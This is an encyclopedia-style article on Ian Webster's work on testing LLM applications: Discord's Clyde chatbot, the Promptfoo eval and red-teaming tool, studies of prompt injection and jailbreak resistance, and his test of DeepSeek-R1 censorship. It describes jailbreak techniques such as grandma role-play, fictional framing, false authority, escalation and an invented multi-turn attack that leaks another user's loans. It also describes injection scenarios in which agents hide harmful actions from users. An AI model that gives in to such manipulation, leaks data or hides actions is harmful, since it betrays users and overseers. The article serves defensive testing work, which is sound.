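# Ian Webster on red-teaming and security testing of LLM applications

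## Discord's Clyde chatbot and the case for testing prompts like code, 2023 to mid-2024

Ian Webster is a software engineer who argues that developers should test products built on AI language models as routinely as they test other software, and that the tests should include deliberate attacks. He led the team behind Clyde, a chatbot on the chat service Discord, and wrote Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool that later became a company and, in 2026, part of OpenAI. *Ian Webster*, a profile by the conference organizer AI Engineer, lists his earlier work: engineering jobs at Room 77 and Google; Asterank, a database of asteroids that Planetary Resources acquired in 2013; and Zenysis, which he co-founded. As chief technology officer of Zenysis, he worked on data software for governments facing epidemics and humanitarian crises. He joined Discord around 2020, started the team that ran its platform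 for outside developers, and moved to language-model products around 2023.

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows. A developer turns it into an LLM application by adding a system prompt and often data, tools and permissions. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. With retrieval, the application looks up documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input so the model can answer from them. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by searching the web or sending email.

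An eval is a repeatable test that runs a model or application on a set of inputs and scores the outputs. An assertion is a pass-or-fail condition for an output, which either ordinary code or another model can check. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find failures before others do. One common attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Another is prompt injection, which uses text to make an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. The injection is indirect when the text is in a web page or document that the application reads. Guardrails are filters that check inputs or outputs while the application is running.

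### Clyde and the grandma jailbreak

Discord (2023) announced the AI version of Clyde, which used OpenAI's technology, in March 2023. Users could type @Clyde in a channel to ask questions, chat at length, or get playlists and GIFs. Discord described Clyde as a free public experiment in "a limited number of servers" (Discord's word for groups), and promised that the bot could read only messages sent to it directly or posted in threads it had created.

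In *Iterating on LLM apps at scale*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Webster (2024) said the difficult part of the launch was "making sure that Clyde didn't teach little kids how to build bombs," not the models or the fine-tuning. Security, legal and safety reviewers, and sometimes policy staff, repeatedly held up launches. They wanted to know how large the risk was before release, and the team needed a way to tell them.

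Webster illustrated the problem by calculating that if one use in a million goes wrong, 200 million uses produce 200 expected failures. The 200 million was his figure for Discord's user base, not the number of people who used Clyde. TechCentral's *Chat app Discord embraces AI* (2023) put the user base at more than 150 million when Discord announced the bot. According to Engadget's *Discord is already killing Clyde, its experimental OpenAI chatbot* (2023), Clyde did not seem to reach everyone, and Discord planned to shut it down on 1 December 2023. The biography in Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* credits Webster with "scaling AI products to 200M users," which is easy to misread as a count of Clyde's users.

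A suite of 1,000 ordinary inputs has about a 0.1% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million failure, and a developer would need roughly three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Webster did not draw this conclusion, but developers have to look for such rare failures deliberately, because ordinary tests will almost never find them by chance.

Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI* describes a Discord user who asked Clyde to play a late grandmother who used to talk at bedtime about her job at a weapons factory. Clyde responded with specific ingredients for an incendiary weapon. Another user, after being refused, got around the refusal by asking for a cartoon episode in which the characters make the incendiary substance but discourage others from doing so. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists the case in its incident monitor under 19 April 2023. The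 AI-generated summary in its *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) mentions prompt injection, but this was a jailbreak, since the user was working around the model's safety rules. Webster said the trick originated on Discord and called himself its "victim number one."

The episode also shows that the one-in-a-million picture, which suits random faults, is misleading for jailbreaks. Once people have shared a jailbreak, anyone can repeat it at will, so its rate depends on how many people want to use it.

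### How the first Promptfoo ran an eval

A month later, on 21 May 2023, Webster introduced Promptfoo in *An open-source framework for prompt engineering* (2023). The post is about prompt quality and does not mention attacks. Webster wrote that tuning a complex prompt was "like playing whack-a-mole" because a fix for one case broke another that seemed unrelated. He thought most developers were working by trial and error. Many still were two years later. In *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), a study of how people test LLM-based software, one participant recalled that "we mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results," though others had written scripted test cases.

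An early README for Promptfoo described its goal as "test-driven prompt engineering," named after test-driven development, in which programmers write the test before the code. The developer lists prompts, models and test cases, and the tool runs every combination. In an invented example, a public library tests two prompts for its help chatbot. Both contain the opening hours and the rules on lost cards, and the friendly one adds "Reply in one warm sentence."

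```yaml
prompts: [plain.txt, friendly.txt]
providers: [openai:gpt-3.5-turbo, openai:gpt-4]
tests:
  - vars: {question: "When do you close on Sunday?"}
    assert:
      - type: javascript
        value: output.includes('5 pm')
  - vars: {question: "Give me the weekend hours as JSON."}
    assert:
      - type: contains-json
  - vars: {question: "I lost my card and I feel stupid."}
    assert:
      - type: llm-rubric
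        value: is kind, and explains how to replace the card
```

Two prompts, two models ("providers") and three questions make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 outputs. Code checks the first two questions, the second of which asks for JSON, a data format that other programs can read. For the third, a grading model reads the output and the written criterion and returns a verdict. The results might look like this:

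| Test | Plain, GPT-3.5 | Plain, GPT-4 | Friendly, GPT-3.5 | Friendly, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday closing time | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Weekend hours as JSON | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Lost card | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Total | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With GPT-3.5, the friendly prompt fixes the lost-card answer but breaks the JSON, which is an example of the whack-a-mole problem. A developer who tried only the lost-card question would have shipped the regression. The failure in the plain GPT-4 column is different. If the model wrote "17:00," for example, its answer was right and the assertion was too narrow.

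Webster ranked four ways to grade a model's output. Code comes first because it is cheap, fast and gives the same result every time. Semantic checks come second; they convert two texts into lists of numbers and measure how close their meanings are. Model graders come third and human raters last. He did not claim that any of this was new, and called it "normal stuff" for anyone improving a complex system.

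Outsiders found Promptfoo useful early on. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2023) recommended in September 2023 that teams assess it, and reported in November 2026 that its own staff still used it for evals. The programmer Simon Willison also had a good first impression, though his trial shows that a headline score can mislead. In *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals*, Willison (2025) ran another developer's questions about US food assistance and got 78 passes, 47 failures and 50 errors. Promptfoo displayed a pass rate of 44.57%, or 78 out of 175, which counted the errors in the total. Those errors came from a setting that Willison had misnamed, so the affected tests produced no outputs. Without them, the rate is 78 out of 125, or 62.4%.

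### "Evals are just tests"

Webster's June 2024 talk drew on a year of practice and was mostly about testing habits. He argued that if evals are just tests, developers should be able to run them on a laptop without a cloud service, understand each metric at a glance, and run dozens a day out of habit. At Discord, every pull request (a proposed code change) got an eval. In the simplest version, the developer pasted a link to the results into the pull request, and automation could come later.

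The evals were meant to be small, with one for moderation and one for each tool, alongside one large test of the whole application. A single test of web search can fail because the agent never searched, because the live page changed overnight, or because the summary was wrong. Webster therefore kept one suite that checks whether the agent decides to search and another that gives the model fixed pages and checks only the summary, so that the cause of a failure is easier to identify. Because its pages are fixed, the second suite will not reveal what happens when a live page contains hostile text.

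He also wanted evals to be deterministic where possible. The determinism of ordinary software tests carries over only partly, because a code assertion returns the same result for the same output, but the model may produce a different output on the next run.

Webster's favorite example was a test of whether Clyde sounded casual, as Discord wanted. A team could easily have trained a classifier or set up a model grader to measure this, but his team checked whether the reply began with a lowercase letter. He said this got them "more than eighty percent of the way there" for about 1% of the work, though both figures are impressions and he offered no measurements to support them. Such a check may miss other problems. In a complaint on Discord's support forum, *Clyde AI seems to be growing worse*, one user found the chattier Clyde less accurate and quoted a flippant reply that would have passed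 the check because it opens in lowercase with "if I'm all you rely on."

Webster said the team was tempted to add another exception to the system prompt each time an eval failed. These additions helped less and less and then made Clyde worse, until the team deleted many of them and left the model room to do the reasonable thing. This is awkward for a test-driven method, because narrow tests encourage that kind of patching. In long conversations, the weaker models also drifted back to a generic chatbot personality, which users hated. The team tried to correct this by occasionally inserting a GPT-4 reply at random. Webster said this "worked okay", but he was unsure whether it was a smart idea.

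In 2023 Webster had advised growing companies to collect test cases from their users' ratings of outputs. At Discord, for privacy reasons, he could never feed live conversations back into the evals, so he took examples from employees' own use of Clyde and from public posts on Twitter and Reddit. Those posts probably overrepresent funny and scandalous responses.

All of this comes from Webster's own account of his project. In the talk, he makes a good case that the method was practical enough for developers to keep using, but he gives no before-and-after figures to show whether it made Clyde safer. Engadget noted that screenshots on Reddit showed Clyde "could easily be coaxed into spouting vile language."

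### Whether the graders can be trusted

Webster's preferred code checks can reject correct answers, and the "17:00" answer above is a mild example. *General-Reasoner* (2025) sampled 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini model had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them, while a checker that was itself a model accepted 78.7%. Gemini makes mistakes too, but they are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores for the same outputs moved by up to 88 points out of 100 depending on how the scoring was set up. Both results concern questions whose right answer can be phrased in many ways. They are much weaker evidence against checks such as "is this valid JSON," where the form is the requirement.

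Model graders differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a model grader leaned toward accepting wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems, with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the grader agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time but leaned toward rejecting good answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only about 3% of those they rejected, calculated from the paper's counts. A developer cannot know which way a grader leans without checking it against human verdicts. Checking that its scores are consistent is not enough, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that tracked a human panel only weakly.

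Good written criteria help model graders a great deal. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap models scored exam answers much as expensive ones did when given a rubric, and that without one, scores were inflated and graders agreed less with each other. Tone is harder to grade. When *BenGER* (2026) compared a model grader with blind human reviewers on German legal answers, agreement was lowest on presentation and form. Legal answers are very different from casual chat, but the result gives the lowercase check some support because it suggests that model graders may be less reliable on matters of style.

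### Write the test first, or find the failure first?

The more serious objection concerns where test cases come from. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a paid course on evals, so they have no interest in talking developers out of them. Yet their *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025) answers "generally no." They recommend writing evals "for errors you discover, not errors you imagine," arguing that ordinary software fails in predictable ways, whereas a language model can fail in endless ways that nobody will guess beforehand.

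Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, recommends collecting about 100 varied records of real sessions, annotating at least the first 30 by hand, grouping the problems, and only then choosing what to automate. They report spending 60 to 80% of development time on this analysis and on evaluation. A model grader needs another 100 to 200 human-labeled examples for each type of failure, which is a good reason not to build one for a failure that may never happen.

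Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, describes trying Anthropic's eval tool with a colleague on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool proposed several possible failures and recommended an eval for call transfers before either of them had read any of the conversations. This was the wrong order, because they could not tell whether call transfers were a real problem. Husain was still impressed by how many real issues the tool found.

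The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Husain and Shankar also want prompts under version control and quick code-based checks on code changes. They reject similarity scores for most applications, while Webster had ranked them second. Webster's practice at Discord was closer to theirs than "test-driven" implies, since he looked for real failures wherever privacy rules let him. *AI Evals* holds that nothing replaces real interactions and puts invented data last, but a team that has not launched has few to read, and Webster's reviewers wanted their answer before launch.

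Husain and Shankar have the stronger argument on product quality. The overstuffed system prompt at Discord suggests that a team can act on every failed test and still make the product worse. They allow an exception for fixed rules, such as never mentioning competitors, where writing the eval early may be fine. For a similar rule, a ban on weapon recipes, only half of the test is easy to write in advance. Discord could have written the assertion on the first day, but it lacked the input because nobody on the team had thought of the grandmother. Near the end of the talk, Webster proposed having one model keep inventing such inputs while another judged the replies.

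## Automated attacks as a routine test, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Webster founded a company around Promptfoo with Michael D'Angelo, a longtime friend who had led engineering at Smile Identity. That July, in *Promptfoo Raises $5M to Fix Vulnerabilities in AI Applications*, Webster announced a $5 million seed round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Discord's chief technology officer was among the backers.

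The founders have given two reasons for moving from evals to red-teaming. In *Celebrating 100,000 Users* (June 2025), D'Angelo wrote that testing normal use "wasn't enough" and that teams also had to look for vulnerabilities. According to Summify's *Breaking AI to Fix It* (2025), a machine-generated summary of a podcast interview, Webster thought evals were becoming a commodity and preferred the more valuable security market.

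### The application or the model

The seed announcement argues that developers can best reduce risk at "the application layer, where the model meets the real world." Webster's examples of failures there are a chatbot that promises someone a free car, a support agent that reveals database records, and a homework tutor that gives political opinions. The big labs' red teams look for different failures, and a lab can hardly test for these because it does not know what each application is supposed to do.

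Webster discussed red teaming with Anjney Midha, an a16z partner who had worked with him at Discord, in the August 2024 podcast *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams*. He asked for less talk of existential threats and more of "the here and now." He said that only about five labs could afford specialized red teams and that "the rest of us are left in the dark", so the tools should be open source. Both men argued that regulation should address applications and uses rather than models.

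California was then debating SB 1047, a bill about the largest models. Lawfare discussed the bill with its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. In another a16z interview, Midha objected that it tried "to regulate the model layer itself" instead of malicious uses. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

The case against Webster's position is that application developers can't fix some harms. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon can use a lab's own chatbot or write their own application, in which case the developer is the attacker. If the model's weights are downloadable, that person can also remove every filter around it. The lab has to address such risks in training or by restricting access to the model. Governments have since acted on models directly. Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* describes a 2026 US export-control directive on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's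 models.

Webster's argument is strong for behavior that is a failure only because of what the application is for, and evidence suggests that the application layer matters for general harms too. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. But none of this supports regulating only how models are used. The shortage of red teams outside five labs is a good reason to offer free tools, but it doesn't affect whether the law should bind those labs.

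### One run, step by step

Early red-teaming tools worked through fixed lists of harmful prompts. Klein (2025) explains in *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents* that Promptfoo instead generates attacks from a description of the target. Suppose the invented library chatbot from the earlier eval can now look up a cardholder's loans.

The developer first describes who uses the application, what it is for, and what each user may see. Next, the developer chooses risks to test for, which Promptfoo packages as "plugins." A library, for example, might test for leaks of personal data and unwanted political opinions. A model then turns each risk into specific goals, such as getting the loan history of someone other than the logged-in reader. Finally, the developer picks "strategies," or methods of pursuing a goal.

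The simplest strategy sends one message per goal. The more powerful ones run a loop in which an attacker model writes a message, the chatbot replies, a judge model scores how close the reply came to the goal, and the attacker revises. An invented run might go like this:

| Round | Class of approach | Chatbot's reply | Judge's score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain request | Refuses | 0 |
| 2 | False claim of authority | Asks for a staff login | 2 |
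| 3 | Urgency and a sympathetic story | Offers to check "household" loans | 5 |
| 4 | False claim of kinship | Lists another reader's loans | 10 |

The attacker model uses the scores to choose which approach to develop, and the partial success in round 3 leads to the break in round 4. Where possible, the verdict should rest on firmer evidence than the judge's opinion. If the library creates a fake reader with distinctive loans, ordinary code can check whether those titles appear in a reply.

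The developer then fixes the fault, preferably by having the lookup tool take the card number from the login, so that the chatbot cannot fetch anyone else's loans however persuasive the user is. Adding another line to the system prompt is tempting but weaker, because the attacker could try a fifth story. After the fix, the developer reruns the attacks, and also the ordinary evals in case readers can no longer see their own loans.

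Some methods spread the attack over a conversation. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates, building each new request on the model's answers. If the model refuses, the automated version can take back the last message and try another. *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (Zorz, 2026) lists Crescendo among the techniques in open-source tools, which include Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak and Promptfoo. Meta's GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) gives the attacker model a set of techniques and lets it switch between them as the conversation develops. Promptfoo added GOAT in November 2024.

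Multi-turn attacks are Webster's best argument for automation. In *Why social engineering now works on machines* (December 2025), he told a16z's Joel de la Garza that a target may become vulnerable only after 30 or 50 messages. A human tester who gets a refusal at turn 12 has to rebuild the whole conversation. He said Promptfoo can hold 30,000 conversations with a target, where people would manage a couple of dozen.

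He would like developers to get these results before they merge their code, though many teams still test just before launch. Promptfoo predicted in its 2025 funding announcement that continuous adversarial testing would become "as fundamental as unit tests," with an automatic check on every change to a model, prompt or tool. But 30,000 conversations of 30 messages each come to 900,000 messages, far too many for every pull request, so a team would need a small suite for daily changes and a large one before release. Outsiders can run the basic workflow, as the security firm NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) demonstrates with Promptfoo on a deliberately vulnerable application.

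### Webster on injections and jailbreaks

Webster's October 2024 guide *Prompt Injection* attributes the problem to how language models read. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved web page as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Later research quoted by Willison (2026) supports this. In a study of "role confusion", changing the style of injected text but not its meaning cut average attack success from 61% to 10%. The models apparently inferred who was speaking partly from the text's style.

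The guide recommends several layers of defense. Automated red-teaming before release comes first, followed by guardrails. The design of the system should limit the damage: the model gets only the permissions it needs, runs in isolation from other systems, and waits for a person's approval before critical actions. Webster warns that strict filters also make an application less useful. He calls injections "a problem for the foreseeable future" and a side effect of the way current models are built, and he tells readers that their application is "almost certainly" vulnerable. (The company has edited the guide since 2024, so some of the wording may be later.)

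*Jailbreaking LLMs*, from January 2025, treats jailbreaks as social engineering, the art of talking people into things. The classes of attack include false authority, fictional or academic framing, emotional pressure, gradual escalation, and encodings that hide words from a filter. Webster proposes six layers here:

- cleaning up the input
- monitoring the conversation for manipulation
- looking for suspicious patterns across users and sessions
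- filtering the replies
- regular red-teaming
- a plan for responding to incidents

Webster admits that monitoring conversations is "extremely difficult to do in practice." He expects attackers to keep finding ways around any single defense, though he does not call jailbreaks unsolvable.

The two guides blur the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking. The first classifies Clyde's grandma exploit as prompt injection, though it was a jailbreak. Promptfoo's later *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* distinguishes the two more clearly. The difference matters for repairs because a developer can restrict what an injected agent can do but cannot retrain someone else's model to resist jailbreaks.

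By December 2025 Webster had moved his emphasis away from injections and jailbreaks. He told de la Garza that they are "more like techniques, not the end all be all," and that the question is what they expose. De la Garza gave an example from his own firm. A supplier's AI tool refused when someone asked for another company's report by name, but when the person asked for "my report," it cycled through data belonging to other customers. The request was innocent, so a test suite that only counted successful jailbreaks would have missed the leak.

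This is right for data and tools, where a developer can remove the harm even if the model remains as easy to manipulate as before. It is less helpful for a weapon recipe, because the model's answer is itself harmful and a jailbreak is the usual way to get it.

### How well the models of 2026 resist

The best public evidence on indirect injection comes from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several labs and the British and American government AI institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and let the attacker write part of the material the agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave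 it out of its final answer, so that the user would not notice.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with some successes against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers had more information than they normally would, including the preceding conversation and the exact action to aim for, but they got only one turn, so they could not escalate gradually. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas.

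Newer models do much better. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios, and the success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI has trained its models against GPT-Red, an attacker model that learned by playing against defender models. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections. One class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now works less than 10% of the time.

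The 0.05% is impressive, but it overstates the model's security because the model had been trained against this attacker. Other attackers get different results. In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon and said no other known benchmark had any. PromptArmor has an obvious interest in making that claim.

Jailbreaks also remain possible. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. For biological misuse, Gemini 4 Neon's figure is 6.2%.

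Defenses added to a model have a worse record. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of jailbreak and injection defenses, found that attackers who adapted to a defense could get past it. Dziemian and colleagues note that the reported attack success rate for some of those defenses had been 0%. Webster's "almost certainly" now looks too strong for a well-designed application on one of the best models, but his "foreseeable future" has held up. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved.

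### What an attack success rate means

Many of these percentages cannot be compared with each other. In December 2025, D'Angelo explained in Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that the figure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which prompts are in the test, and who judges the replies. He drew heavily on *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, so the argument has support from outside his company.

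Attempts make the largest difference. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 98% chance in 392. D'Angelo chose 392 because, in one published comparison, the paper's own method got that many tries per prompt and a rival method got only one.

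Claude Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate after 15 attempts, while the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is the rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, 0.5% per attempt would come to about 7% after 15, which is higher than Opus 5's 2.0%. The attacks also differed, so this comparison is only rough.

Independence is a large assumption. Suppose a test has 100 goals and an average success rate of 1%. If each try has a 1% chance of success on every goal, an attacker with 100 tries per goal will reach about 63 of them. If every try succeeds on one goal and none succeeds on the other 99, the attacker will reach only that one, however many tries there are. The two situations need quite different repairs, but a developer cannot distinguish them from the average alone, so separate results for each goal are much more useful.

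The prompt set can inflate a score even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues audited ten "political activities" prompts from a jailbreak benchmark on which frontier models had shown success rates above 80%. According to D'Angelo, one prompt clearly violated the usage policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answered the last two was behaving correctly. He advises running the prompts first with no attack, since a high "success" rate at that stage means something is wrong with the test.

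Judges also distort the results. Suppose two systems each give a harmful reply half the time. The first system's judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. The second system's judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Both judges are right 80% of the time, yet the second system appears much less safe.

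A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses nearly everything. To account for this, the index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures both whether models answer harmless requests and whether their refusals hold under attack.

An application can still be vulnerable after a test in which every attack fails. Even if the attempts were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 300 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. For zero in 129, the number of browser scenarios for Opus 5, the limit is about 2.3%. Test attacks are also not a random sample of what people will try. When OpenAI rebuilt the Gray Swan competition's scenarios and compared human attackers with GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. GPT-Red therefore succeeded in most of the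 scenarios where the humans had failed.

A clean test result also goes out of date when a developer changes models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. A developer who upgraded to it without rerunning the tests could miss that difference.

### Automated and human attackers

Webster's injection guide says that automated red-teaming "tends to be more effective than manual" work because there is so much to search. OpenAI's 84% against 13% supports this but does not settle the matter for tools like Promptfoo, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs and keeps it in-house. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side had, which is the first thing to ask after D'Angelo's post. OpenAI is also not neutral, since it had agreed to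 buy Promptfoo four months before it published the comparison.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But users chose whether to automate, and only 5.2% did. They were probably more skilled than the rest, which may explain some of the gap. On some creative challenges, people working by hand were about five times as fast when they succeeded. The authors work for Dreadnode, a security company with its own stake in the findings.

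A fair contest between human and automated attackers may be hard to arrange. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human competitors range from experts to beginners, so their average understates what the best can do. Comparing the two by number of attempts is also unfair, because a program can easily make orders of magnitude more. None of these studies compares Promptfoo with a skilled human team on the same application under the same budget, which is the comparison a customer would want.

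Automated attacks are useful as a routine test even if machines are not better attackers than people, because they cost less and can be repeated after every change. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that the cost of human work limits both the number and variety of test cases, and describes mixed systems in which people guide or filter what a model generates. Mulla and colleagues also recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out.

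Promptfoo relies on people to come up with much of what its attacker models try. It keeps a database of more than 400 research papers and turns the most effective methods into strategies. This may change as models find new kinds of attack themselves. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that once worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

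## The DeepSeek-R1 censorship study, January 2025, and its critics

In January 2025 Webster used Promptfoo to test a model instead of an application. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. Anyone could download R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's US chart. Users were already sharing questions that DeepSeek would not answer. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster tried to measure how common these refusals were.

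Webster wrote questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, and added synthetic ones for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic. He sent them to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies.

R1 normally puts its reasoning between two markers, but among the first replies, those that recited the party line contained no reasoning. Webster's assertion therefore only checked for the closing marker and counted a reply without it as censored. About 85% of the replies failed this check, which gives the 1,156 in the title. Webster thought most of the prompts that passed were not specific enough to China.

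Webster then ran Promptfoo's automated jailbreaks on the censored prompts and found the censorship "brittle." R1 would often answer if the question was about another country, asked for historical background or was part of a story. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on a larger scale. Getting R1 to begin its usual reasoning produced full answers to 97.86% of 10,030 prompts it had censored. R1 also summarized and translated articles on sensitive subjects without any sign of censorship.

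Webster speculated that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum necessary" to satisfy the Chinese government. Another experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that such censorship can require little training data. They added 30 censored replies about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting small model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. This fits Webster's guess, but it is not evidence of what DeepSeek did or what the government asked for. Models from labs that work hard on safeguards also get jailbroken, so an easy bypass is weak evidence of low effort.

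### Political censorship or an ordinary refusal?

The prompts are the weakest part of the study. Many of them ask for help with something that a model might refuse in any country. Webster's own example asks how to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. (This is an odd request, since broadcasters in Taipei are free to support independence.)

When Naseh and colleagues gave the published prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, it refused about 83% of them, almost as many as R1 had. They concluded that a large share of the prompts were harmful or unsafe even apart from their Chinese political subject. Readers therefore could not tell from the two percentages which model was censoring for political reasons.

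If both tests used all 1,360 prompts, o3-mini-high answered about 231. R1 therefore censored between 27 and 231 of the prompts that o3-mini-high answered, or at most 20% of the 1,156 that Webster counted as censored. This range is uncertain because papers give different sizes for the dataset. Naseh and colleagues put it at 1,156, so they may have tested only the prompts that R1 had censored, in which case o3-mini-high answered about 197 of those. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) gives both 1,360 and 1,330.

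Despite the overlap, R1's replies were not ordinary safety refusals. In response to the broadcasting request, R1 called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and looked forward to reunification under the Communist Party. A safety policy against harmful requests would not produce that answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots, describes similar scripts. It reports that DeepSeek, when asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, praised China's "independent judiciary" both times and never named her.

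Webster could have used this wording to separate the two kinds of refusal. A model grader could have checked whether each reply presented the Chinese government's position as fact, though it would have made some errors.

Another solution is to remove the harmful prompts first. Naseh and colleagues collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. They then kept the questions that R1 censored, which left the 10,030 mentioned above. R1 gave a party-line answer to 97.3% of these and refused to answer the rest. This set is much better evidence of political censorship than Webster's 85%, but it cannot provide a censorship rate because it contains only censored questions. To measure the rate, the researchers used a separate set of 30 questions in each of 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories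 and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

Yadav and colleagues adapted Webster's prompts to six countries, added others based on censored tweets, and then made a second version that dropped the harmful request and only asked whether the model could answer questions about the topic. GPT-4o completely refused 37.4% of the original requests but only 7.0% of the topic-only questions. For a distilled R1, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one, the figures were 25.8% and 11.8%. The distilled R1 therefore refused fewer of the original requests than GPT-4o but more of the topic-only questions, as one would expect if more of its refusals were political. This is only indirect evidence about Chinese censorship, because many of the prompts concern countries other than China.

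### Does missing reasoning mean censorship?

Webster's shortcut holds up better than his prompts. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 skipped its reasoning both when it recited the party line and when it refused outright. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, measured the connection on a distilled R1 with 70 billion parameters. They used 300 replies, half of them refusals. Missing reasoning caught 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals. In counts, this comes to roughly:

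| | No reasoning | Reasoning present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Not a refusal | 96 | 54 | 150 |

This is poor performance for a refusal detector, with 96 false alarms among 150 replies that were not refusals. But Webster was looking for censorship, which is broader than refusal. Rager and colleagues read the replies and found that some of the false alarms were short answers to harmless questions, while others were longer answers that followed official Chinese positions. For Webster's purpose, the longer answers would be correct hits and the short ones would be errors, though a set of politically sensitive prompts should produce few short answers of this kind.

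His test would also miss censorship that happens after the reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), it reasoned about the topic and then gave an answer that contained none of the topic's keywords. Webster's assertion would have passed all 72. They also tried 20 topics that were not politically sensitive in China, including the 9/11 attacks and internet censorship in Iran, and found neither problem.

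These rates are far below Webster's 85% for the same model, and the prompts probably explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues asked for general comments on whatever topics the archive contained, including technology and the environment, where they detected no censorship. Webster chose prompts he expected R1 to censor, so his 85% cannot be used as a general rate for questions about China.

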